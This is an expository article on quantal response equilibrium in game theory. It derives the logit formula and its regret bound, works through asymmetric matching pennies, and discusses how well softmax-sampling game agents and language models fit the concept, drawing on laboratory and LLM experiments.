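# Quantal response equilibrium as a tool for evaluating agents that sample their moves

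## What quantal response equilibrium is

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a solution concept in game theory, which means it is a rule for working out how players might behave when each one's result depends on what the others do. In a QRE, every player chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, and expects the other players to do the same. "Quantal" is a statistical term for a choice among separate options. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* and fitted it to data from laboratory experiments, where people often stray from Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium is the standard solution concept, and under it every player always chooses a best available action.

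The same idea suits computer programs that draw their moves at random, with better-looking moves more likely, against opponents that do the same. An agent is a fixed program with fixed settings, and a player is a seat that an agent can fill in a game. The agents play a base game, such as poker or Diplomacy. In the meta-game, each player chooses an agent, and the player's payoff is that agent's average result in the base game. An equilibrium of the meta-game shows which agents are worth choosing when the other players also choose sensibly.

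### Games, strategies and Nash equilibrium

A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. Take a lopsided version of matching pennies, with two players called Row and Column. Row picks Up or Down, Column picks Left or Right, and each cell gives Row's payoff first:

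| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row prefers the outcomes (Up, Left) and (Down, Right), and Column prefers the other two. The game is ordinary matching pennies with one payoff raised from 1 to 9.

A mixed strategy gives a probability to each of a player's actions. If Column plays Left with probability p, Row's expected payoff, or average earnings, is 9p from Up and 1 − p from Down. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A player's regret is how much it could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, Row's expected payoff is 4.5 from Up and 0.5 from Down, so Row averages 2.5 and has a regret of 2. Column's two actions have the same expected payoff, so Column has no regret.

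A Nash equilibrium is a set of mixed strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, so every player's regret is zero. In this game, no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If Row always plays Up, Column plays Right, so Row switches to Down, Column switches to Left, and Row returns to Up. Both players therefore have to mix, and a player with zero regret mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff. Row is indifferent when 9p = 1 − p, so Column plays Left with probability 0.1. If q is the probability of Up, Column is indifferent when 1 − q = q, so Row plays Up with probability 0.5. Each player's probabilities come from the other player's payoffs, which is a strange feature of mixed Nash equilibria and the point on which QRE gives a different answer.

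### The logit formula

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities: raise e to the power of each number, then divide each result by the sum of them all. Logit QRE, the usual form and the one meant by "QRE" unless stated otherwise, applies softmax to expected payoffs:

p_i(a) = exp(λ U_i(a, p_-i)) / Σ_b exp(λ U_i(b, p_-i))

Here p_i(a) is the probability that player i chooses action a, p_-i stands for everyone else's mixed strategies, U_i(a, p_-i) is player i's average payoff from action a against them, and the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The multiplier λ, called the precision, sets how sharply choice responds to payoff. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(λ × the difference in their payoffs), so an action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely at λ = 1 and about 148 times as likely at λ = 5. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs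 doesn't change the probabilities.

Multiplying the payoffs by a constant changes play in the same way as multiplying λ by that constant, so Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, describe precision as a quantity in units of inverse payoff. A reader can't tell from λ how noisy the play is without knowing the payoff scale. The reciprocal τ = 1/λ, the equilibrium temperature, is in units of payoff and is often easier to think about. It differs from the sampling temperature T, the number by which a model's raw scores (its logits) are divided before it draws a move or a word.

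One player's response to known opponents is easy to calculate. Finding an equilibrium is harder because the opponents' probabilities, which are inputs to the formula, must also come from that formula. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that applying the formula to the players' strategies gives the same strategies back.

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that such a fixed point always exists. Softmax responses vary continuously with the strategies they respond to, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for any continuous map from the set of mixed strategies to itself. At λ = 0, payoffs drop out of the formula, so the only QRE is for every player to choose uniformly. If λ goes to infinity along a sequence of QREs and the strategies converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any such sequence. In almost every game, following the QRE path from uniform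 play leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium.

At intermediate values of λ, a game may have several QREs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give an example in which two people each choose high or low effort and the lower effort determines what both receive. An extra unit of effort costs 0.4 and brings in 1 only if the other person makes it too. When λ is fairly high, this game has three QREs: one in which nearly everyone chooses high effort, one in which nearly everyone chooses low effort, and one in which the probability of high effort is about 0.37. When λ is low enough, only one QRE remains, and high effort is more likely than low. This is because noise pulls everyone towards choosing each option with equal probability, and against a partner who plays that way the extra unit brings in 0.5 on average and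 costs 0.4. The low-effort equilibrium therefore disappears. If the extra unit cost more than 0.5, the high-effort equilibrium would disappear instead.

### Private noise

Softmax is one of many curves that rise with payoff. Two standard derivations justify choosing it, and they start from quite different assumptions about what the player is doing.

In the first, the player is a strict maximiser whose payoffs contain something that outsiders cannot see. Each action's expected payoff comes with a private shock, so that the player ranks actions by U(a) + τ ε(a) and takes whichever comes top. The shocks are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve under which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Action a wins when, for every other action b,

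ε(b) < ε(a) + λ(U(a) − U(b)).

If ε(a) has a fixed value x, the probability that a is chosen is the product of the probabilities that each other action has a lower noisy payoff. Each factor is an exponential, so the exponents add. Averaging over x gives the integral of e^(−x) exp(−S e^(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(−λ(U(a) − U(b))) over all actions b, including a. This integral equals 1/S, and multiplying the numerator and denominator by exp(λU(a)) gives the softmax formula.

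The shocks can be interpreted in more than one way. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention errors in calculating an action's value, perhaps because thinking takes effort, and real parts of the payoff that the analyst's model omits. Under the second interpretation, players make no mistakes. Each player knows its own shocks, while the others know only their distribution, and the QRE is an exact equilibrium of a game with private information.

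In this derivation, a shock has to be large to overturn a large difference in payoff, so the more payoff an error loses, the less often a player in a QRE makes it. A player that errs at a fixed rate regardless of the payoffs, for example by picking a random move one time in twenty, does not follow the formula.

### Payoff plus entropy, and the bound on regret

The second derivation has no shocks. The player chooses a whole mixed strategy p so as to maximise

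Σ_a p(a) U(a) + τ H(p), with H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one action has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, ln(m), when all m actions are equally likely. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero, with a multiplier μ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, gives U(a) − τ(ln p(a) + 1) − μ = 0. So ln p(a) equals U(a)/τ plus a constant, which is softmax again. The objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents this result and its consequence for games, which is that a logit QRE is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an altered game where each player's payoff includes an entropy bonus.

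Bland and Turocy describe softmax play as the most random play that earns a given total payoff when the expected payoff of each move is held fixed. In this description, λ is the rate at which randomness trades against payoff.

A bound on regret follows in two lines. Let a* be the best action against the others' play. Choosing a* for certain has zero entropy, so its score in the maximisation is just U(a*), and the softmax strategy p must score at least as much:

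U(a*) ≤ Σ_a p(a) U(a) + τ H(p).

Subtracting the expected payoff from both sides leaves the player's regret on the left, so the regret is at most τ H(p). Since H(p) is at most ln(m) and τ = 1/λ, no player's regret in a QRE with m actions per player exceeds ln(m)/λ. For 21 actions and λ = 100, the bound is 3.04/100, or about 0.03. If payoffs are win rates between 0 and 1, no player could raise its win rate by more than about three percentage points by switching strategies.

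The bound also explains why quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the precision λ grows. ln(m)/λ approaches zero, and strategies that leave every player with zero regret form a Nash equilibrium by definition.

Regret here means regret in the original payoffs, without the entropy bonus. The objective that includes the bonus can fall while play improves. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. At τ = 1 the maximised objective is 1.680, more than any action's payoff, and at τ = 0.1 it is 1.0007. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the objective by about 0.68, even though the best action's probability rises from 0.506 to 0.993. Low regret concerns payoffs rather than strategies, so a QRE in which no player can gain much by deviating may still be some distance from every Nash equilibrium.

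### Matching pennies, worked through

In the game above, Up beats Down for Row by 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, and Left beats Right for Column by 1 − 2q. With two actions the softmax formula needs only these differences, and the QRE is the solution of

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10p − 1)))
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2q))).

Set λ = 1 and start Column at Left 0.5. Row's response is Up with probability 0.98. Against that, Column plays Left only 0.28 of the time, to which Row responds with Up at 0.85, and Column goes back up to 0.33. In this game the to-and-fro dies down, at Up 0.894 and Left 0.313. (In other games it can go on for ever, so it is no general method of solution.) The whole path looks like this:

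| λ | Up | Left | Row's regret | Column's regret | Bound, ln(2)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | 0.418 | 0.539 | 0.277 | 1.386 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 | 0.226 | 0.246 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.861 | 0.191 | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.117 | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.607 | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
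| Nash | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0 |

As λ increases, the probability of Up rises from 0.5 to nearly 0.9, then falls back to 0.5. Uniform play and Nash equilibrium both give Up a probability of 0.5, but almost every QRE between them gives it a different one. This will surprise anyone who thinks of QRE as Nash equilibrium with some noise around it. The regrets stay well within the bound throughout. At λ = 10, neither player could gain more than about 0.02 by changing strategy, but the probability of Up is still more than ten percentage points from its Nash value.

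The effect comes from Row's payoff of 9 at (Up, Left), which we can replace with a variable x. In the Nash equilibrium, Row's probabilities must keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs do not contain x, so Row still plays Up with probability 0.5 as x increases from 1. Only Column's probabilities change, with Left played with probability 1/(x + 1). In the QRE at λ = 1, Row's probability of playing Up rises from 0.5 at x = 1 to 0.722 at x = 4 and 0.894 at x = 9.

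In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up with probability 0.5 because Column would stop playing Left entirely if Up became any more likely. In a QRE, Column always plays both moves with some probability. At λ = 1 it still plays Left 31% of the time, three times the Nash rate, which makes Up worth 2.81 to Row and Down only 0.69. Row therefore favours Up. Column favours Right, but only to a limited degree, because it has at most 1 at stake and smaller stakes produce weaker responses. Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium, with Row getting 2.59 instead of 0.9 and Column 0.65 instead of 0.5.

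The direction of the effect does not depend on setting λ = 1 or on using softmax. In Row's equation q rises with p, and in Column's p falls as q rises, so the two curves cross exactly once. Raising x lifts Row's curve and leaves Column's unchanged, so the crossing moves to a higher q and a lower p. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) proves this for a version of the same game with slightly different payoffs. Economists call this the own-payoff effect.

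### The laboratory evidence

People also show the own-payoff effect, which helped the concept's reputation considerably. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues discuss an experiment on the game worked through here, with 1 added to every payoff, which changes neither equilibrium. Row players chose Up significantly more than half the time, and Column players chose Left significantly more than a tenth of the time. A QRE with one precision for both players, estimated from this game and a second one together, did not match the exact frequencies, but it got the direction of both departures from Nash right.

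McKelvey and Palfrey's own example was an experiment by Jack Ochs in which the large payoff was 4 and the Nash equilibrium probabilities were 0.5 for Up and 0.2 for Left. Over three successive blocks of 16 rounds, players chose Up with frequencies of 0.527, 0.573 and 0.610, and Left with frequencies of 0.366, 0.393 and 0.302. The best-fitting QRE for the third block is almost exact, at 0.614 and 0.301, but the best fit for the first block overestimates Up by nine percentage points. In the last four rounds, the frequency of Up fell to 0.455 and the best fit is the Nash equilibrium itself, though four rounds provide very little data. Bland and Turocy reproduced all four fits, as had Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, using the game-theory software Gambit.

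A pricing experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe in the primer is more striking, because nobody fitted the precision to its data. Two sellers each name a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper one sells one unit, while the other must match the lower price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting always pays, so the only Nash equilibrium is 60 for both, whatever the fraction. When the fraction was 0.2, prices averaged about 68. When it was 0.8, they averaged 121. A logit QRE with a precision taken from an earlier, unrelated experiment predicts averages of 78 and 128. The predicted prices are well above 60 because the sellers' errors reinforce each other. If my rival sometimes prices high by mistake, I lose less by pricing high, so I do it more often. That makes high prices a better response for my rival, and the whole distribution moves up.

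Researchers found similar results in auctions, bargaining and coordination games, and, using a sequential version of QRE, in games where players take turns. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong wrote that QRE "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash", and they wanted researchers to judge other models against it instead of against Nash equilibrium (quoted in Haile and colleagues).

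Logit QRE gets the direction of departures from Nash equilibrium right, but not always their size. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) reanalyzed 16 matching-pennies games from two earlier studies and measured the distance between each theory's prediction and the observed pair of frequencies. The distance averaged 0.147 for Nash equilibrium and 0.064 for the best-fitting logit QRE. Logit QRE has a free parameter that Nash equilibrium lacks, yet a statistical test still rejected logit QRE in 11 of the 16 games.

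One of those two studies is more damaging than the average suggests. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested the prediction that multiplying the payoffs makes play more precise, just as multiplying λ would. Their data gave it little support, and a version in which players differ in precision fitted significantly better. So a single λ, held constant across payoff scales, describes people poorly, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it describes programs any better.

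### Regular QRE

Softmax is one curve among many, and much of what this section derives from it holds more widely. In their 2005 paper Goeree and colleagues define a regular QRE as a fixed point of any response rule that meets four conditions:

- every action has a positive probability;
- the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs;
- raising one action's payoff, with the rest unchanged, makes that action more likely;
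- an action with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff.

Logit QRE meets all four conditions, as do the version with normally distributed shocks instead of Gumbel ones and a rule that makes probabilities proportional to a power of the payoff. Under the power rule, doubling every payoff has no effect on the probabilities. The conditions exclude shocks that make a worse action more likely than a better one, which can happen when the shocks to the worse action are far wider than the shocks to the others. With no restriction on the shocks, QRE can fit any behaviour, a criticism that bears on how to test it.

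The regular class still rules out a great deal. In the matching-pennies game with the 9, the fourth condition requires Up to have at least probability 0.5 if Left has more than 0.1, and Left to have at most 0.5 if Up has more than 0.5. Together, these requirements restrict Up to between 0.5 and 1 and Left to between 0.1 and 0.5, a rectangle covering a fifth of all possible pairs. The logit path is a single curve through this rectangle. Across their 16 games, Friedman and Mauersberger found that the regular region came within 0.009 of the data on average, and their test rejected it only twice, but it covered 18% of all possible pairs. The logit form fits less closely because it gives only one pair of probabilities for each λ, which also makes it possible to compute.

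## When softmax sampling amounts to quantal response

Many game-playing programs draw their moves from a softmax distribution, as players in a logit QRE do, but the inputs are different. Instead of expected payoffs multiplied by λ, a program uses its logits divided by the sampling temperature T:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(z(b)/T)

Here z(a) is the logit of option a. A policy network takes a position as input and computes a logit for each move. A language model computes a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) and builds its answer by drawing one token after another.

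If two options have logits 2 and 0, the program chooses the first with probability 98% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the option with the highest logit approaches 1, and as T grows, the options become equally likely. Some systems drop the least likely options before the draw (top-k or top-p truncation). This gives the dropped options probability zero, whereas quantal response gives every option a positive probability. An agent has fixed settings, so the same network run at T = 0.5 and at T = 1 counts as two agents.

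### The log-odds condition

The log odds between two actions are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a softmax sampler they equal (z(a) − z(b))/T, and for a logit quantal response they equal λ(U(a) − U(b)). The two agree when, for every pair of actions,

z(a) − z(b) = β(U(a) − U(b)),

with the same positive number β throughout. Then λ = β/T, and the equilibrium temperature τ is T/β. If a network's logits rise by 4 for each extra game won, sampling at T = 1 gives λ = 4 and τ = 0.25 wins. The two temperatures have the same value only when β = 1. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, set the two softmax formulas side by side and treat λ as the counterpart of 1/T, on the stated assumption that a language model's logits are proportional to expected utility. Everything depends on that assumption.

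With two actions and one set of opponents, any agent that favours the better action meets the condition for some β. With three actions, ranking them correctly is not enough. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0. If the payoffs are 1, 0.5 and 0, then β = 2 fits both gaps. If the payoffs are 1, 0.9 and 0, the first gap needs a β of 10 and the second a β of 1.1, so no single β fits. Changing T doesn't help, because it divides all the log odds by the same number. If the highest logit belongs to a bad move, lowering T only makes the agent play that move more reliably. For a single λ to describe a whole game, β has to be the same in every position.

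The condition uses payoffs against the actual opponents, which change when the opponents change, while the logits of a fixed program stay the same. In the matching-pennies game of the previous section, Up beats Down by 4 against a Column player that tosses a fair coin. An agent with logits 4 and 0 plays Up 98% of the time at T = 1, which is a quantal response to that opponent with λ = 1. A Column player that responds to this agent with λ = 1 plays Left only 28% of the time, which reduces the advantage of Up to 1.76. The agent's log odds are still 4, so its λ is now 2.3. If Column plays Left less than 10% of the time, Up becomes the worse action and no positive λ describes the agent.

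In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's strategy must be a quantal response to the other's actual strategy, not just to some opponent. In the QRE at λ = 1, for example, Row's log odds of playing Up are 2.13, which equals Up's expected payoff advantage against Column's noisy play.

### Training that leads to quantal response

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, can produce agents that meet the condition. Many such programs estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the payoff they expect from it. Garrido-Merchán describes logit QRE as the fixed point of a self-play loop in which every agent applies softmax to its Q-values at a fixed temperature. Each agent estimates its Q-values against the others' current play and updates its own play, which changes the others' Q-values. If the loop settles, the agents' choices produce the same Q-values they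 were based on, as QRE requires. At a low enough λ it must settle, because the softmax response is then a contraction, which means it brings any two sets of strategies closer together, and repeating it leads to a single fixed point.

Entropy-regularised training adds the entropy bonus of the previous section to each agent's payoff, so in a game with one decision per player it also targets a quantal response equilibrium. It comes close to quantal response only if the temperature stays fixed, the Q-values are accurate and training has more or less converged. Many training runs lower the temperature as they go, so the finished agents may lag behind the equilibrium for the final temperature.

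The sampling temperature also matters after training. Halving T for one agent doubles its λ against unchanged opponents, but halving it for all agents doesn't produce the QRE with twice the precision. Suppose that agents have converged to a QRE with λ = 1 in the matching-pennies game, with Up at 0.894 and Left at 0.313. An evaluator who wants sharper play sets T = 0.5 for both, which doubles their log odds, so Up rises to 0.986 and Left falls to 0.171. The QRE at λ = 2 has Up at 0.861 and Left at 0.191. Up is less likely in that equilibrium than at λ = 1 because Column plays Left less often, but halving T makes Up more likely because Row's logits still reflect the payoffs against Column's old strategy.

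Researchers have also tried to steer language models toward this kind of equilibrium. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a heterogeneous QRE, in which the temperature may differ between agents and between states of the game. They prove that it is unique when the entropy term outweighs the agents' influence on each other's incentives, but they warn that this condition can be too conservative for large language models and use it mainly as a design principle. One version of their system learns a distribution over ways of prompting unchanged language models, and another fine-tunes the models. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, these versions beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 and 8.5 percentage points, respectively. However, accuracy is a poor test of the log-odds condition, and in the first version quantal response applies to the choice of prompt, not to the tokens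 the models then sample.

### Imitation, language models and the reference policy

A network that learns to imitate human players need not meet the condition. Its training pushes its probabilities at T = 1 towards the frequencies of human moves, so its log odds approach the log ratios of those frequencies. If every human in the data gave a logit response to the others with the same λ, the network would learn that response too. But suppose that half of them always find the best of three moves and the other half pick at random. The network would then play the best move 67% of the time and each of the others 17%, no matter how much worse the others are. Even if the network copies a quantal response exactly, that response is to the people in the data, and the network may face quite different opponents.

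Language models are further from the condition. They learn first to predict text and then to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and neither stage ties the logits to the payoffs of a particular game. Their choices can depend on an option's name or its place in a list. A reference policy, written ref(a), is a way to represent such a bias. It gives the probabilities with which the agent would choose if payoffs made no difference, and the response becomes

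p(a) ∝ ref(a) exp(λU(a)).

This formula comes from the same maximisation as the plain softmax, with the entropy bonus replaced by a penalty for departing from the reference. The agent maximises Σ_a p(a)U(a) − τ Σ_a p(a) ln(p(a)/ref(a)). A uniform reference gives back the ordinary logit response. The log odds now have two parts:

ln(ref(a)/ref(b)) + λ(U(a) − U(b)).

If the reference gives 0.8 to the first option in a list and 0.2 to the second, the bias is ln(4), or 1.39. At λ = 1, the second option must be worth 1.39 more than the first for the agent to be equally likely to choose either.

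In this form, lowering T no longer has the same effect as raising λ. Suppose the formula describes an agent at T = 1. Sampling at another temperature divides both parts of the log odds by T, so lowering T strengthens the bias and the response to payoffs by the same factor. As T approaches 0, the agent settles on the action with the highest ln ref(a) + λU(a), which may not be the one with the highest payoff. Raising λ with the same reference strengthens only the response to payoffs, which eventually outweighs the bias.

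An evaluator can separate the two parts by presenting the same choice in both orders. Suppose an agent chooses an action 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the payoff part, and half their difference, 0.90, is the bias towards the action listed first. This tells the evaluator little unless the reference stays the same across many positions, because the formula could fit any behaviour if the reference were chosen freely in each one.

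Two recent experiments show how large such biases can be. In Foster (2026), *Do Language Models Mix?*, the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose Z about 74% of the time when its options were labeled W and Z, even though each letter stood for each action equally often. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had models play a bluffing game against copies of themselves. Each player holds a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. When the instructions were written as a story about claims and bluffs, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers. When the same incentives were described formally or as a bare list of payoffs, it bluffed on 65% to 67%. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on about 59% under all three descriptions.

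A change of reference policy could represent the shift in GPT-4o-mini's behavior, but the cause is uncertain. Unlike the other two versions, the story used the word "bluff" and did not repeat the range of legal claims each round. The wording also changed for both players, so the chance of a challenge, and therefore the payoff from bluffing, may have changed.

### Games of many moves

Poker, chess and Diplomacy involve many decisions, and a player can make mistakes at each one. In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended QRE to such games in *Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*. Their version, agent QRE, applies the logit formula separately at each decision point. ("Agent" here means a player at a single decision point, not a program.) The formula uses each move's expected payoff given how everyone will play from then on, including the player's own later mistakes. Where information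 is hidden, as in poker, this expectation also averages over the cards the opponents may hold, weighted by how likely each holding is given their noisy play.

The alternative applies softmax once, over complete plans for the whole game, and the player then follows the chosen plan without error. A program that samples each move separately is much closer to the agent form.

Small error rates add up over a long game. An agent that errs on 2% of its moves has a 45% chance of playing 40 moves in a row without a mistake. If a winning line needs 40 exact moves and any slip loses, the line is worth 0.45 to this agent, and a simpler line that wins 60% of the time is better. A program that takes its values from perfect play would rate the two lines at 1 and 0.6. Softmax over those values is not agent QRE, because they don't account for the agent's own later errors. Changing the sampling temperature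 T also changes the agent's later play, and therefore the payoffs of its current moves, so λ = β/T can't generally hold at several temperatures with one set of logits.

The 2% depends on the position. Suppose an agent has two moves, one of which lowers its chance of winning by 0.5, and it plays the bad one 2% of the time. The log odds of the good move over the bad one are 3.9, so λ is about 7.8. With the same λ, it would choose a move that loses only 0.05 about 40% of the time. The error rate also depends on the number of bad moves. If one good move has log odds of 5 against each of 29 bad ones, the agent plays each bad move about 0.6% of the time, but it plays one of them 16% of the time.

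Entropy-regularised learning differs from agent QRE in these games, because it counts future entropy as part of a position's value. Garrido-Merchán gives the one-player case, known as the soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = τ ln Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

V(s) is the value of state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from action a plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For example, a player may have to choose between ending the game with a payoff of 1 and moving to a position with ten moves, each of which also ends the game with a payoff of 1. Under agent QRE, the two options are equally likely. Without discounting, the soft value of the second position is 1 + τ ln(10), where τ is the temperature, so the entropy-regularised player chooses it 91% of the time at any temperature. The extra τ ln(10) comes from the number of moves available there and adds nothing to the payoff, so an evaluator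 who fits agent QRE to such a program may take this preference for a mistake.

### Moves made of tokens, and reasoning before the answer

A language model usually writes a move as several tokens, and the temperature T applies to each token. At T = 1, the probability of a move is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At other temperatures, applying T to each token gives different move probabilities from applying it to whole moves.

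Suppose move A begins with its own token and has probability 0.4 at T = 1, while moves B1 and B2 share a first token and have probability 0.3 each. Applying T = 0.5 to whole moves squares their probabilities and rescales them, which raises A to 47%. Applying it token by token does the same to the first-token probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers A to 31%. With token-by-token sampling at T = 0, the model never plays A, even though A is its most likely move at T = 1. Even if whole-move probabilities met the log-odds condition at T = 1, they would generally fail it at any other temperature.

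The vocabulary also contains far more than legal moves. When Foster raised T to 2, 13% of the replies from Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, were invalid. The software that runs the game determines how such replies are handled. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that theirs had silently replaced empty answers with a fixed move. These replacements, which were not sampled from a softmax, made up 99.5% of the recorded moves of one model, Kimi K2, in the bluffing game.

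Reasoning weakens the connection between logits and moves further. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probability of a move is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

p(a) = Σ_r p(r) p(a | r),

where r is a piece of reasoning. By the end of it the answer is often close to certain. If 70% of the reasoning leads firmly to one move and 30% to another, the logits at the last step are extreme in both cases, and changing the temperature for that step alone would have almost no effect. The randomness comes from the hundreds or thousands of tokens before it. An evaluator can still fit a λ to the resulting choices, but can't read it off the final logits.

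Huang and colleagues tested how such choices vary with T in a task without an opponent. They told GPT-4o-mini how many red and blue balls each of two boxes held, how likely each box was to be selected, and the colour of a ball drawn from the selected box. The model had to write a short calculation and then name the box. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each answer is right, so the payoff difference is known exactly. The model answered each of the 400 scenarios 20 times at every temperature.

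With a payoff of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the fitted λ was infinite at T = 0, 13.25 at T = 0.5 and 8.93 at T = 1. This means that when one box has a 55% chance of being right, the model names it 93% of the time at T = 0.5 and 86% at T = 1. λ falls as T rises, as it should, but doubling T from 0.5 to 1 cut it by only a third. If λ = β/T held exactly, λ would have halved. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether that difference is real. An appendix lists coefficients twice as large, 26.49 and 17.86, with standard errors of 10.23 and 5.44, so a ratio of 2 is well within the uncertainty. The regression also counted each scenario twice, once as a mirror image, which adds no information.

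They were mainly interested in voting, which again changes the relation between T and λ. A higher T reduced the model's performance when it gave one answer per question, but improved it when the final answer was a majority vote over three or five answers. A quantal responder's answers vary more when the evidence is weak, so several answers together give information about the strength of the evidence that a deterministic answer does not. When an agent chooses its move by voting, the precision of that move differs from the precision of a single answer. For example, if one answer has a 73% chance of favouring the better of two actions, a majority of three has an 82% chance.

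In a game, an effect of temperature can be hard to detect. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the bluffing game against itself at four temperatures. It bluffed on 57%, 65%, 50% and 55% of its low numbers as T rose from 0.3 to 1. The standard errors are about five percentage points, and ten games per temperature are too few to rule out a modest trend. Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that a λ fitted to a model's moves reflects both the model's preferences and the provider's sampling settings, and that separating the two would require access to the token logits.

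### Asymmetric matching pennies with language models

Foster provides the most detailed evidence, from a game much like the one in the previous section. Row earns k times a base prize at (Top, Left), twice the base prize at (Bottom, Right), and the base prize otherwise. Column earns the base prize at those two outcomes and twice the base prize at the other two. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left with probability 1/k. Foster posed each decision in a new conversation, with "another participant" as the opponent. He used twelve versions of each problem, which varied the letters for the actions and the order in which they were listed, and collected 40 replies to each version from three open-weight models. The prizes were hypothetical.

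Foster varied the temperature only when these models answered immediately, with a single letter. In equilibrium at k = 8, Column plays Left 12.5% of the time. Gemma 4 played it 28.1% of the time at T = 0.25, 26.7% at T = 0.5 and 31.7% at T = 1.5. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 thus moved its play towards one half and away from equilibrium. The other two models, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron, played Left more than half the time at every temperature.

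A drift towards one half is compatible with quantal response, since QRE also approaches uniform play as λ falls, but this drift is too small. Gemma 4 played Top about 97% of the time as Row, so against a copy of itself Right was worth about 0.94 base prizes more than Left. Given that difference, its Left share at T = 0.25 implies a λ of 1.0 per base prize. At T = 1.5, λ should be a sixth of that, which would put Left at 46%, but the observed share implies a λ of 0.83.

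Differences among the twelve versions explain this. At T = 1 and a base prize of $100, Gemma 4's share of Left ranged from 2.5% in one version to 97.5% in others, although the payoffs were identical. The overall share of about 30% is mostly an average of versions in which the model nearly always chose Left and versions in which it nearly always chose Right. Within versions, the less common action's average share rose with temperature from 1.5% to 6.9% over the whole experiment, but this hardly changes the average across versions. At T = 0, each version would yield one fixed choice, and the overall share would be the fraction of versions that yield Left.

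The size of the prizes had little effect either. If λ is fixed in dollar terms, a tenfold increase in every prize should multiply the log odds by ten, turning a 60% share into 98%. Foster found that the increase moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points.

When the models reasoned first, at T = 1 or the provider's default, their play became nearly deterministic. Foster added three commercial models to this part, with ten replies per version. All six played Top more often as its prize rose, which looks like the own-payoff effect that QRE predicts and people show. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt. Quantal response also requires Top to be the better action against the actual opponent, and this is easy to check by pairing each model's Row play with its own Column play. Top beats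 Bottom by (k × share of Left − 1) base prizes, which at k = 4 gives:

| Model | Top as Row | Left as Column | Advantage of Top, in base prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 99.8% | 16.2% | −0.35 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 2.3% | −0.91 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97.2% | 47.4% | 0.90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 19.4% | −0.22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 33.6% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 0.0% | −1.00 |

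Four of the six favour the worse action against a copy of themselves, so no logit QRE with positive λ fits them, nor does any other regular QRE. Their choices might still be good responses to some other opponent. Foster read a sample of the reasoning and found that Gemini, as Row, usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize, so it chose Right. Each choice makes sense given its own forecast, but the two forecasts are not consistent with each other, as an equilibrium requires.

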